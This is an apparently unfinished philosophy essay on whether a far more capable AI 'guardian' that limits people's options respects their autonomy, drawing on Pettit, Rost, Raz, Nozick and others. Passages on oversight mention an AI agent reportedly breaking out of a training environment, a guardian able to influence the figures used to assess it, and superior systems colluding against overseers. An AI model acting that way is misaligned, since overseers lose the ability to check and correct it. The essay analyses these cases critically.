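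Carter and Kramer better explain what the farmer is able to do, and Pettit better explains her position. Both matter to her autonomy. She can be like a tenant whose landlord may end the lease without notice but never does. She plants an orchard, raises her children and runs her life by her own values, so she largely governs herself. But she lacks something like Feinberg's right to autonomy, the authority to decide without anyone's permission. On relational accounts such as Oshana's, that lack would itself be a loss of autonomy.

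### Is republican freedom possible at all?

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that nobody could ever meet Pettit's standard. Among 1,000 residents living under variant E, any 600 could band together and drive out one of the others, and she could not stop them. Laws and police protect her only as long as enough people uphold the laws and enough police officers do their job. A new body to watch the police would also consist of people, who might join the 600. If the mere capacity to interfere makes someone unfree, then she is unfree in every possible society.

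One answer is that 600 people who have never organised are not an agent and have no common will to impose on anyone. That is true, but crowds can organise quickly, and it would be odd if she became unfree the moment they did.

A better answer is that domination comes in degrees, which Luck notes Pettit himself allows. We can then ask how much domination each arrangement leaves instead of which one removes it. But this seems to make probability matter again, because the obvious way to rank dominating powers is by how likely their holders are to use them.

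Republicans can avoid that by counting the obstacles to interference instead of people's inclinations. The 600 residents have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust each other to keep to it, and any of them may refuse. Those obstacles remain even when tempers are high. The guardian in variant A only has to decide to interfere. Even human tyrants need soldiers, clerks and jailers who might disobey, but a superior system that does its own work may not need anybody. By this measure, the residents are under some domination in E and a great deal in A, so the two variants still differ despite Simpson's objection.

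### Can people contest what they cannot follow?

All of this assumes that variant E is possible, meaning that residents can contest the decisions of a system far more capable than they are. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of good government have always assumed that governors and governed have roughly equal mental abilities. Nobody had to state this assumption because it had always been true.

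Central banks show how people normally control an institution that knows more than they do. Legislators know less about money than central bankers, but with help from their own economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers about it and appoint new ones. These checks work separately, so the governor of a secretive bank may still have to answer to a committee or be replaced. Rost argues that the checks fail together when the gap in ability is radical, because each requires overseers who can judge the institution's work for themselves.

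Suppose each of three checks has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious abuse. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all fail together because the overseers can't follow what is going on, they will miss it 20 per cent of the time, the same as a single check.

Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand a machine. Its reasoning may be opaque, and better tools for looking inside it could then help. Or it may be incomprehensible, so that people could see every step and still not follow. A system whose advantage comes from thinking in ways that humans can't would lose that advantage if it were limited to reasoning they could follow. The residents could try to judge it by its results, but the guardian might be the only one able to tell what would have happened under other rules, and it could influence the figures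 they used to assess it.

A formal right to overrule the guardian doesn't help much if nobody can exercise it. Even among human institutions, a right to object is often weaker than it looks. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected to a draft law about collective action by workers. They had enough votes to force the European Commission to review the draft, but not to stop it. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because member states' governments didn't support it.

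The guardian might agree to let people correct it or shut it down, which would make it what AI researchers call corrigible. Rost observes that a corrigible superintelligence accepts constraints it could overcome. Rost also leaves open that it might come to endorse them through its own reasoning, because it valued people's trust. That would be a good outcome, but to a republican the guardian would still be a kindly master. If it obeys the residents only because it thinks it should, it also decides whether to keep obeying them.

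One objection is that Rost's result is a foregone conclusion, because the tests come from democratic theory and a system defined as surpassing all humans is bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, for instance, while algorithmic sentencing tools do badly on legitimacy. This answers only part of the objection, because the tests may be fair to banks and courts while the verdict on superintelligence could still follow from Rost's description of it as a system that exceeds its overseers in nearly every relevant way. The useful question is how far a system can exceed its overseers before control fails, and Rost doesn't put a figure on that.

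People can judge some things they could never have produced, as when a mathematician checks a proof she would never have found. Rost therefore suggests limiting a superior system's authority to matters where people can judge the outcome. The guardian's limits on mountaineering might qualify, since residents can count deaths for themselves. But they couldn't easily check a forecast that some harmless-looking way of life would ruin their grandchildren in sixty years.

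Rost also suggests having several superior systems that check one another. The residents would only need to be able to back one system against another, without outthinking any of them, just as a jury that knows no chemistry can still choose between two expert witnesses. If the systems made a deal with one another, however, the residents would face a version of Simpson's coalition that needs only a handful of members.

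Residents also need physical control over the limits. If the guardian runs the fences around the mountains, it can ignore a vote to reopen them. A rule that limits lapse unless residents renew them would help only if residents also operated the fences, so that the mountains would open if they did nothing. A vastly more capable guardian might get around that too, or persuade people to renew the limits every time. Variant E therefore looks feasible when the gap in ability is moderate and people can still check results and keep physical control. When the gap is extreme, variant E may differ from variant A only in having elections.

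### Promises to keep people in control

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

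*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a passage in which Altman and Brockman come close to Sparrow's view. They write that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control," so they accept that friendliness isn't enough. Limiting the gap between AI and people also makes more sense to a republican than promising to use power well, because if Rost is right, the gap itself defeats people's attempts at control.

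But a limit restrains someone only if others can enforce it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits (Downes, 2026). That is too harsh, since the proposal is for rules that several companies would share, but as it stands the public would depend on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI says that it temporarily halted work on its strongest models in September because one of its AI agents had broken out of a closed training environment, and that the halt hurt it competitively. The decision may have been admirable, but outsiders could not have insisted on it.

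A statement by Andy Burnham, the UK Prime Minister, on the same day comes nearer to the republican standard. He wants nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He proposes that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should be open about risks, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage them. He also says elected governments should shape AI's future. Britain hopes to secure an agreement along these lines, the Manchester Compact, while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

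Burnham demands the power to step in, which is close to what Pettit means by control, but it is doubtful that anyone can supply that power. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute warned Burnham in a letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems.

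It also matters which humans keep control. A government with complete command of a guardian could use it against its own citizens, who would then be under a human master with better tools. Working elections help, but only for people who can vote in them. Hamilton points out that global companies can affect people in countries whose governments struggle to hold those companies to account. An AI company's systems may set limits for a resident of Peru, who gets no vote on how British or American officials supervise the company.

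OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, deals with a more ordinary relationship, between a model and its user. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) presents five values that now organise the document. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that forecast as her decision. It should also support people's efforts to oversee, correct and shut it down.

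These rules forbid a model from becoming a guardian on its own initiative. OpenAI had already explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that its models should not pursue it on their own judgment, and gave respect for human autonomy as one reason. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully live up to the Spec. Even if they did, OpenAI would still set the outer limits by writing the Spec. Developers build products inside those limits, and users direct the model's work within what both OpenAI and the developers allow.

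So users are in something like variant A, with OpenAI as the guardian and much less at stake than a way of life. Unlike the residents, they can switch to another company, which gives OpenAI a reason to listen to them, although a weak one if every company sets the same boundaries. A user who thinks a boundary is wrong can complain to OpenAI or leave, but she would need a law to force the company to change it.

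## Can benefit or consent justify the limits to a competent adult?

A guardian that answers to nobody can still defend closing the mountains by telling a resident that the ban does her good or that she agreed to it. People have made both arguments for human governments, and the argument from benefit seems stronger when the guardian is a far more capable system.

### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that benefit to a competent adult doesn't justify limiting her choices. If an adult of ordinary understanding affects only herself, or people who don't mind, he thought she should be perfectly free to "do the action and stand the consequences."

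Mill allowed an official to use force in one case, when a man is stepping onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that seizing the man and turning him back doesn't really infringe his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. But if crossing is only risky, *On Liberty* permits just a warning, because nobody else can judge whether the person's reason for crossing is worth the risk, unless that person is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

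High-altitude climbing is risky but not certain to kill, so Mill would have the guardian warn climbers rather than stop them. The guardian could reply that Mill was thinking of officials, who know little about the people they stop, whereas it can estimate a climber's chances on a particular slope better than she can. But she also has to judge how much the summit is worth to her. If the guardian could work that out too, it would find that some climbers have good enough reasons to go, and its superior knowledge would then be a reason against a general ban.

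### Checking whether she means it

Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exception into a general position. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that preventing harm a person risks to herself is never a good reason for a criminal ban if her choice is voluntary enough, but always a good reason if her choice is substantially less than voluntary.

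The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates soft paternalism with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. In its version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until they knew whether he understood the danger. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he did understand it.

Soft paternalism would let the guardian check on would-be climbers. For example, it could require each climber to hear how people have died on her route and then wait a month. Variant A (limits only) goes further by closing the mountains even to people who would pass any such check.

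Human governments often defend blanket bans on the grounds that they can't examine everyone. Suppose 100 residents want to climb, and 70 of them badly underestimate the danger. An official who can't tell which 70 must either let everyone climb or stop everyone, including the 30 who understand the danger. A far more capable guardian could probably tell them apart, so it has less excuse for a blanket ban than a human government.

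### Conly's case for bans

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise the amount people must save and control how much they can borrow. Her opening example is a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he refused to believe her, she would pull his arm away from his mouth, and she thinks any sane person would approve.

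She argues that many ordinary choices are essentially like his. People seriously harm themselves because of errors in thinking, and telling them the facts often doesn't help. About 20 per cent of American adults smoked when she wrote, despite decades of public education, and she thinks most of them wished they didn't.

Conly also argues against the distinctions other philosophers use to limit paternalism. Choices can be more or less voluntary and more or less informed. A motorcyclist without a helmet, for example, may "sort of know" what a head injury would do to his life. A tax that makes cigarettes unaffordable has the same effect as a ban. Most people accept seat-belt laws but would reject a similar law against something that causes cancer in thirty years, although the harm is just as severe. Conly therefore proposes a cost–benefit test instead, under which a paternalistic law is justified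 if it gives people more than it takes from them, counting its psychological and social harms.

She is right that these distinctions are blurred, but they can still matter. The man with the antifreeze differs greatly from a climber who has buried two friends and knows the death rate on her mountain, even if many people fall somewhere between them.

The climber is also a hard case for Conly because it is unclear what mistake the climber has made. Conly wants laws that help people reach goals they already have. This is what Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, calls internal paternalism, which corrects judgments that are mistaken by the person's own standards. A smoker who longs to quit fits this description. The climber also wants a long life, but climbing matters more to her. To call this a mistake, the guardian would have to decide how much she should value a long life, and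 that would be external paternalism even though a long life is one of her own goals.

Conly wants a democratically elected government, rather than experts, to pass paternalistic laws. She says all human beings reason badly, so their errors give no group a claim to power over the rest. This is a good argument against human autocrats, but it fails against a guardian that doesn't share those errors. Someone who accepted her cost–benefit test would need another reason to keep such a guardian under democratic control.

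### Is it an insult if it's true?

The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong object to paternalism even when it benefits the person. Shiffrin argues that a paternalist takes over something that is rightly another person's to control, because he thinks his own judgment or agency is better. Quong emphasises that the paternalist judges an adult unable to run her own life well and, by acting on that judgment, denies her the standing of an equal.

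The guardian might answer that its low opinion of the residents is accurate, because it really is the better judge. An accurate opinion needn't be an insult. A chess player isn't insulted to hear that a grandmaster sees further ahead than she does. But it is her game, so she would be right to be annoyed if the grandmaster moved her queen, even to the best square.

Shiffrin's objection therefore still holds when the guardian is superior. Quong's is more vulnerable because it rests on a judgment about ability, and that judgment might be true. However, Quong thinks we owe each other recognition that we are competent to run our lives, and a resident can be competent without being the best judge available, just as most people can manage their own money even though they could name a friend who would do it better.

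A machine may also give less offence than a human official. When an official forbids a woman to climb, he implies that he can judge danger and she can't. A machine that stops everybody, including the officials, doesn't rank her below her neighbours. But she still loses the decision, whether or not she feels slighted.

### When does a better judge have authority?

Joseph Raz, whose account of an adequate range of options came up earlier, also explained how being a better judge could give someone authority. He called his theory the service conception, because an authority has to serve the people it directs, and he revised it in an article of 2006, *The Problem of Authority*. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three main conditions:

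1. **Normal justification.** A person would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the authority's directives than by working things out for herself.
2. **Independence.** The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
3. **Dependence.** The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.

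A directive that meets these conditions replaces the reasons it rests on. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who accepts the board's authority doesn't add the ban to her reasons for and against the toys and weigh them all again, because the board has already weighed those reasons.

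It might be sensible for a resident to always follow a guardian that judges danger better than she does. Suppose she judges some danger correctly 80 times in 100 and the guardian does so 95 times. If she always follows the guardian, she will be right 95 times. If she follows it only when she agrees, she is acting on her own judgment every time and will be right 80 times.

The first two conditions give different results for different decisions. A resident who handles a dangerous pathogen has strong reasons not to infect herself or the town. If the guardian's rules about seals and waste would prevent mistakes she might otherwise make, they meet the first condition. They also meet the second, since few people would have a life that was more their own if they devised their own way of containing a virus. The guardian therefore has authority here, except where the resident knows better, for instance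 because she has noticed that a valve in her laboratory sticks. Much of the case for the rules also depends on protecting other people, so they are only partly paternalistic.

Choosing a career is different, even though the guardian might predict more accurately than an eighteen-year-old which work would suit her. Raz thought that autonomous people are, in the words Kirby quotes, "part creators of their own moral world." Their projects and commitments partly determine what is valuable for them. A woman who has fished for ten years has reasons to go on fishing that didn't exist when she started, so the guardian couldn't have consulted them beforehand. Deciding for oneself therefore matters a great deal in choosing a career, and the guardian should normally only advise. It might still have authority over climbers' ropes and oxygen. An extremely deadly occupation could be an exception, because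 the second condition requires weighing the two values and doesn't give deciding for oneself automatic priority.

The third decision is who should govern. Suppose the guardian could pick a better government than the voters would. The independence condition fits elections awkwardly, because no voter decides the result for herself. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that normal justification fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that good outcomes can't completely explain democratic authority. An election gives each citizen an equal share in a common decision, and even an excellent appointment by the guardian would take that away. In practice, the guardian would also be picking its own overseers, because the government would have to decide which matters to leave to the guardian.

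Critics doubt that better results create a duty to obey, even when both conditions hold. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (Himma 2007) makes this objection in its title, much as Locke and Schapiro did. Raz can answer that many personal decisions, such as whether to accept medical treatment, fail the independence condition. That answer doesn't cover cases like the yacht club, where critics can say that following the board is wise but not a duty.

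### Knowing whom to trust

In 2006 Raz wrote that an authority must be knowable to the people under it, because they can't reliably follow a legitimate authority unless they can form reliable beliefs about which authorities are legitimate. Placani doubts that people can form such beliefs. A person may have good reason to act *as if* the board were legitimate without good reason to believe it is. That person may also have no common scale for comparing better results with deciding for herself, and "better results" is often vague.

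These doubts are much more serious for a guardian than for a yacht club. If Rost is right that people can't assess a radically superior system, then under this requirement the system has no authority over them, however good its rules are. Kirby points out that other passages in Raz seem to allow a government with true beliefs about the good to rule citizens who have false ones, which would help the case for the guardian. But Kirby argues that Raz can't consistently hold both positions. Obeying an authority is an exercise of a person's own judgment only if she believes, on her own judgment, that the authority is legitimate. Someone defending the residents' autonomy therefore has to keep the requirement.

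The service conception also doesn't justify everything that variant A does. Raz was describing directives that a person can recognise and decide to follow. When the guardian's fence makes climbing impossible, she has no directive to follow. Raz's argument supports at most a rule against climbing, so the guardian needs a further argument for the fence.

### Safety and the moral zoo

The guardian might know better about right and wrong as well as about danger. The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold argue that safety seems to require machines that are ethically better than humans. People do terrible things to one another and to other creatures, so a superintelligence that only matched human standards would amplify human faults.

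People who let machines guide them might give up their autonomy, which Price and Vold call the destination problem. The machines might stop them from favouring their own tribe, and do it so skilfully that nobody notices the limits. Price and Vold ask whether we want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo." They accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as when societies gave up the freedom to keep slaves or put children to work in factories.

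These examples all involve harm to others, which makes the conflict between safety and autonomy look milder than it may be. The same is true of the medical example, in which an AI allocates a health system's resources and leaves senior doctors with less discretion. A doctor who can no longer decide which patient gets a bed has lost some control over other people but very little over her own life, whereas a woman who is no longer allowed to climb has lost control over part of her own life.

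Even so, limits meant to protect others can restrict much of a person's life. Most parents spend far more on their own children than on strangers' children who need the money more. A machine that forbade this in the name of fairness could be defended as only preventing harm to the strangers, but it would also control a large part of how people live.

### Ulysses and the mast

Raz gives consent only a small role in justifying authority, although it might seem to avoid these difficulties because a person who agrees to a limit has exercised her authority over her own life. Kirby explains that, for Raz, consent generally can't justify an authority that isn't otherwise justified, though it may be enough when an authority falls just short. Raz also considers the complaint that rulers need a special bond with the people they rule, which consent might create.

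Actual consent is the simplest kind, as when a patient signs a form allowing a surgeon to operate. But a signature binds only the person who signs. If 999 residents agree to let the guardian close the mountains and one refuses, the guardian does not have her consent.

People can also consent in advance to being overruled. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they follow his earlier order. Gamblers do something similar when they put themselves on a register that bars them from casinos for a fixed period.

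Ulysses chose his own limits and understood the danger. The crew were carrying out his plan, and they untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens. All of this could also be true of a resident who asked the guardian to keep her away from cigarettes for a year. The limits would then express her autonomy even on a day when she hated them.

The story of Ulysses fits a commitment to a way of life less well. When Ulysses begged to be untied, the song was affecting his mind, but a resident who renounces climbing at 25 and decides at 45, after long thought, that she wants to climb may simply have changed her mind. It isn't obvious why her earlier decision should bind her. A waiting period of a few months would help here, because a craving usually passes in that time and a considered change of mind usually doesn't. A community that binds itself also binds members who never asked for it, whereas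 Ulysses bound only himself.

### Would she have agreed?

Without a resident's signed consent, the guardian may still say that she would agree if she were thinking clearly. Doctors reason this way when they give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because she would have wanted one.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) discusses two objections to such reasoning. The first is that only actual consent has force, and hypothetical consent can no more replace it than imaginary water can quench thirst. The second is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to go on living, then her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

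Enoch answers the second objection by pointing out that she might have agreed for any number of reasons, such as fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctors don't need to know her reason, only that she would have agreed.

Enoch's answer to the first depends on why actual consent matters. He compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist, whose faith forbids it and is central to who she is. The other is terrified of needles and regards his fear as something to overcome. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the frightened man, but he finds treating the Christian Scientist at least more troubling, because it goes against her deepest commitments. He calls the value at stake non-alienation, which a life has when it fits the commitments the person identifies with.

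Enoch's other example involves a much smaller choice. At dinner he asks his daughter for the salt, and she withholds it because she worries about his health. He replies that he understands the risk, but it is his body and his life. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. She violates his sovereignty, his right to the last word on the matter.

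Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve non-alienation, because it can show what fits a person's commitments, but it can't serve sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is his, what he would have decided in other conditions is irrelevant.

Suppose a resident takes up climbing soon after a divorce and half hopes that someone will stop her. The guardian could plausibly say that, on reflection, she would consent to a ban on climbing, and that the ban doesn't alienate her from her own life. But if she still insists on going after hearing this argument, the guardian violates her sovereignty by stopping her. A resident who has built her life around the mountains wouldn't consent on reflection, and the ban would both alienate her from that life and violate her sovereignty.

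The hospital case also differs from the guardian's because the unconscious patient can't answer, so treating her doesn't override any decision of hers. The residents are awake, and if the guardian relies on what they would say instead of asking them, it is using weaker evidence. If it also brought them up, as in variant D (formation), it would be citing commitments it had given them.

Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, applies the distinction to politics. He had already argued in 2017 that a dictatorship could suit everyone's deep commitments and still be a dictatorship, because the people it governed would have no say. Much of the disagreement about benevolent guardians comes from this difference. Someone who cares mainly about non-alienation can imagine a guardian good enough to accept, but someone who cares mainly about sovereignty can't,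 because making the guardian wiser doesn't give the people it governs the final say.

### The tale of the slave

If the residents need a say, how large a say would make them free? In *The Tale of the Slave*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine being the slave in nine successive cases.

| Case | What happens to you | Who decides what you may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A brutal master treats you however he likes | The master |
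| 2 | He beats you only for breaking stated rules, and gives you some free time | The master |
| 3 | He divides things among his slaves fairly, by need and merit | The master |
| 4 | You work for him three days a week and have four to yourself | The master |
| 5 | You may work anywhere for wages, but he takes three-sevenths, can change the share or recall you, and can forbid risky activities that threaten his income | The master |
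| 6 | His 10,000 other slaves vote on all these matters | The 10,000 |
| 7 | You may try to persuade them before they vote | The 10,000 |
| 8 | They will count your vote if they tie, which has never happened | The 10,000, unless they tie |
| 9 | They count your vote along with theirs | All 10,001 of you |

Nozick then asks which step made it no longer the tale of a slave. The final case resembles ordinary democracy, so it seems that a reader who can't find the step must accept that voters are slaves.

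The first four steps make life much better, but the master could reverse any of them. By case 5 you have more room to choose than many employees, and you live under something like variant A. Nozick's example of a risky activity the master might forbid is mountain climbing. In case 6 you get what Nozick calls a "10,000-headed master," who may be kinder or crueller than the old one. In case 7 you gain the right to speak, which a kind single master might also have granted.

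In Case 8, you have a real but tiny amount of power. If each of the 10,000 voted by tossing a coin, they would tie about 0.8 per cent of the time. If each were 52 per cent likely to vote yes, they would tie only about once in 376,000 such votes.

Case 9 doesn't improve those odds, because your vote still changes the result only when the others tie. But it does change your standing. In case 8, your say in the result was a concession from the others, who already had a vote. In case 9, they are all subject to the majority just as you are, and nobody holds a power that you lack.

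Essential Scholars (2023) takes Nozick's point to be that the slave has more freedom at the end but remains very much unfree. On the charitable reading in *A Heap of Slavery*, each step is supposed to leave the essence of slavery untouched, because slavery does not depend on how kindly or cruelly the master behaves. A less charitable reader might suspect a trick, since the same style of argument would prove that no number of pebbles makes a heap.

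That reading works well up to case 5, but it understates the change in case 9, which ends your inferior standing, a large part of what makes someone a slave. Nozick is right that the power over you hasn't shrunk, since the majority can still take any share of your wages and forbid whatever it likes. You are now an equal citizen of a state with unlimited powers, which is better than being a slave but falls well short of running your own life. Running your own life would require a tenth case, in which some decisions are yours alone and you are free to leave. Constitutional rights and open borders are attempts to provide these freedoms.

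Variant E (residents' control) stops at case 9 unless the residents add such protections. It gives the community final authority over the guardian without yet giving each resident final authority over her own life. If the residents vote by 9,000 to 1,000 to keep the mountains closed, the climbers have had an equal share in the decision and still can't climb.

### What consent would have to look like

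Individual consent could fill that gap, but only if residents understood what they were accepting. They could understand a fixed height limit, but if they agreed to whatever limits the guardian later finds necessary, they couldn't know what those limits would be. Since the guardian may be extremely persuasive, residents would also need advice from people or systems it doesn't control.

A resident must also be able to refuse and still live decently. David Hume made this point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. If residents who reject the limits lose their homes or all protection, their signatures are weak evidence of consent. The guardian could do better by limiting only those who sign, as casinos turn away only the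 gamblers on the register. It would then need to keep a path up the mountain open for everyone else.

People who agree to the limits must be able to withdraw later. The process could be slow, but the guardian must not be able to refuse. Withdrawing must also not leave them much worse off. If a woman may withdraw at any time but would lose her pension and her neighbours' company, she can hardly use that right.

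Children born under the limits have not agreed to them. Their parents can accept restrictions on their behalf, but only until they grow up. The guardian could ask for each person's consent at eighteen, on the same terms as everyone else, and treat silence as a refusal. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested a more collective answer, that every law should expire after nineteen years so that one generation could not bind the next. Each new generation could then vote on the limits again, though a young climber could still be outvoted.

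Neither method works if the earlier residents allowed the guardian to destroy an option permanently. A closed mountain will still be there in sixty years. But if one of the two removed ways of life was a religion whose last priest has died and whose books nobody kept, the residents' grandchildren can't bring it back by repealing the ban, even unanimously.

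## Do people become less able to run their own lives under limits set by others?

A right to withdraw consent or repeal a limit is of little use to people who have forgotten how to manage without a guardian. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI far smarter than people that acts in their best interests, and compares life under it to conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who can't. In Krook's scenario, people hand decisions to the AI because it decides better than they do. With less practice, they get worse at deciding, until anyone who insists on choosing for herself ends up worse off. This is a prediction, and we need evidence to know whether people decline in this way.

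People can lose a skill without losing any power over their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the AI model Claude, gives the example of people who rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. On this account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values.

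A resident under variant A (limits only) who never learns to recognise an avalanche slope is like the navigator, at least while the mountains stay closed. She would be much worse off if never facing a serious danger made her bad at weighing risks in general, including those of a loan, a marriage or a promise from the guardian. Nobody has studied this in a community like hers, so the evidence has to come from studies of milder limits on children, old people and AI users.

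### The same rules in two tones

In 1984 the psychologist Richard Koestner and three colleagues asked 44 first- and second-grade children to paint a picture. Some could paint as they liked, while the others had to follow rules about keeping the paints clean and not making a mess. An adult gave one group the rules as orders and told the children to be good boys and girls. With another group, the adult admitted that slopping paint around can be fun and explained that the room and materials had to stay nice for the next children.

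The experimenters then gave each child some free time, with the paints still available. Children who had heard the orders painted less than those who had heard the explanation. They had also enjoyed the painting less and produced less creative pictures. The children whose rules were explained did about as well as those with no rules.

This is good evidence that a limit needn't reduce people's interest in what they are still free to do. But the experiment was small, lasted one session, and measured children's interest in painting, which is very different from the ability to run one's own life. The explanation also appealed to the needs of other children. A guardian that closes the mountains for the climber's own good can't give her that kind of reason, and people may accept a reason about their own good less readily.

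Researchers had long used the word "control" for both harsh and helpful ways of setting limits. Grolnick and Pomerantz (2009) propose keeping it for parenting that pressures and dominates a child, such as getting one's way through guilt. They use "structure" for parenting that mainly guides, such as setting a bedtime and explaining it. The guardian's published rules in variant A are clear and predictable, like structure, but they don't provide guidance, since closing a mountain doesn't teach anyone how to judge its dangers.

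Studies of families are consistent with the painting experiment. Ariana Vasquez and colleagues pooled 36 of them in 2016 and found that children tended to do better at school and have better psychological health when their parents supported their autonomy, for instance by explaining rules and offering choices. Emma Bradshaw and colleagues have since pooled more than 200 studies from many countries and found a similar link between parents' support for autonomy and well-being.

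These correlations don't show which came first. A nervous child may make her parents protective, and parents can pass on nervousness genetically as well as through the rules they set. Much of the research on overprotective parents also relies on memory. Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund (2023), in *Decline in Independent Activity*, cite a review of studies in which adults, usually college students, rated how overprotective their parents had been. Those who gave higher ratings tended to be more anxious and depressed, but an unhappy student may remember her childhood as worse than it was. The link may also be modest. When Bryce McLeod and colleagues pooled 47 studies in 2007, parenting explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in children's anxiety.

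### Children who lost the risky options

Parents in several rich countries have unintentionally done something close to variant A with their own children. Gray and colleagues report that 86 per cent of English primary-school children were allowed to walk home from school alone in 1971, falling to 35 per cent by 1990 and 25 per cent by 2010. In the United States, the share of children who walked or cycled to school fell from 47.7 per cent in 1969 to 12.7 per cent in 2009.

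Over the same decades, children gained more say over what to eat and wear. They lost the activities that involve some risk and responsibility away from adults, mostly because their parents feared crime and traffic. The guardian makes a similar trade when it removes two dangerous ways of life and doesn't interfere with the rest.

Gray and colleagues argue that this loss is a primary cause of the rise in mental disorders among young people. American children's average score on a standard anxiety questionnaire rose by one standard deviation between 1956 and the late 1980s. By the late 1980s, about 85 per cent of children were more anxious than the average child in 1956. The suicide rate among Americans under 15 rose 3.5-fold between 1950 and 2005, and another 2.4-fold by 2020.

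In their explanation, children who solve their own problems come to believe that they can influence what happens to them, which psychologists call an internal locus of control. People who lack this belief are more likely to be anxious or depressed, and the belief declined sharply among young Americans in the last four decades of the twentieth century. If the explanation is right, removing dangers could weaken people's confidence in dealing with any problem, including the dangers that remain.

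Gray and colleagues accept that a correlation between two trends proves little. Their most persuasive other evidence is a study of five-year-olds in Zurich in the early 1990s. Some lived where children could play outside on their own, while others lived in economically similar neighbourhoods where traffic made this too dangerous. The children who could go out had more than twice as many friends and better motor and social skills. Trips to the park with a parent did not make up the difference, partly because parents got bored and partly because they stopped the rougher games.

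In the Zurich comparison, traffic decided who could play outside, so the results are harder to explain by saying that cautious parents have timid children. Different sorts of families may still have chosen the quieter streets. The other evidence is weaker. Children who organise more of their own time score better on tests of self-control, and in one study they still did two years later, but parents may give more free time to children who already handle it well. There is also some evidence that frightening play, such as climbing high into a tree, protects children from phobias. So the parent at the sandpit who eventually lets the child hold something sharp may be right to do it, even apart from what the child learns about glass.

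The timing raises a problem for the larger claim. In England, most of the decline in letting children walk home came before 1990. In the United States, the suicide rate among children under 15 grew by about 2.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 2005, then by about 6 per cent a year from 2005 to 2020. A change that was largely complete by 1990 doesn't easily explain a rise that sped up fifteen years later, although these are different countries and the effects of a sheltered childhood might take years to appear. The suicide rate among older American teenagers also fell between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, even though children did not regain the freedom they had in the 1970s.

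In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt agrees that children lost valuable independence, but blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in anxiety after about 2010. Other researchers dispute that explanation too. The loss of independence is probably one of several causes, and nobody has shown how much it contributed. Anxiety is also different from incapacity, since many anxious adults run their own lives well.

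### Film nights and houseplants

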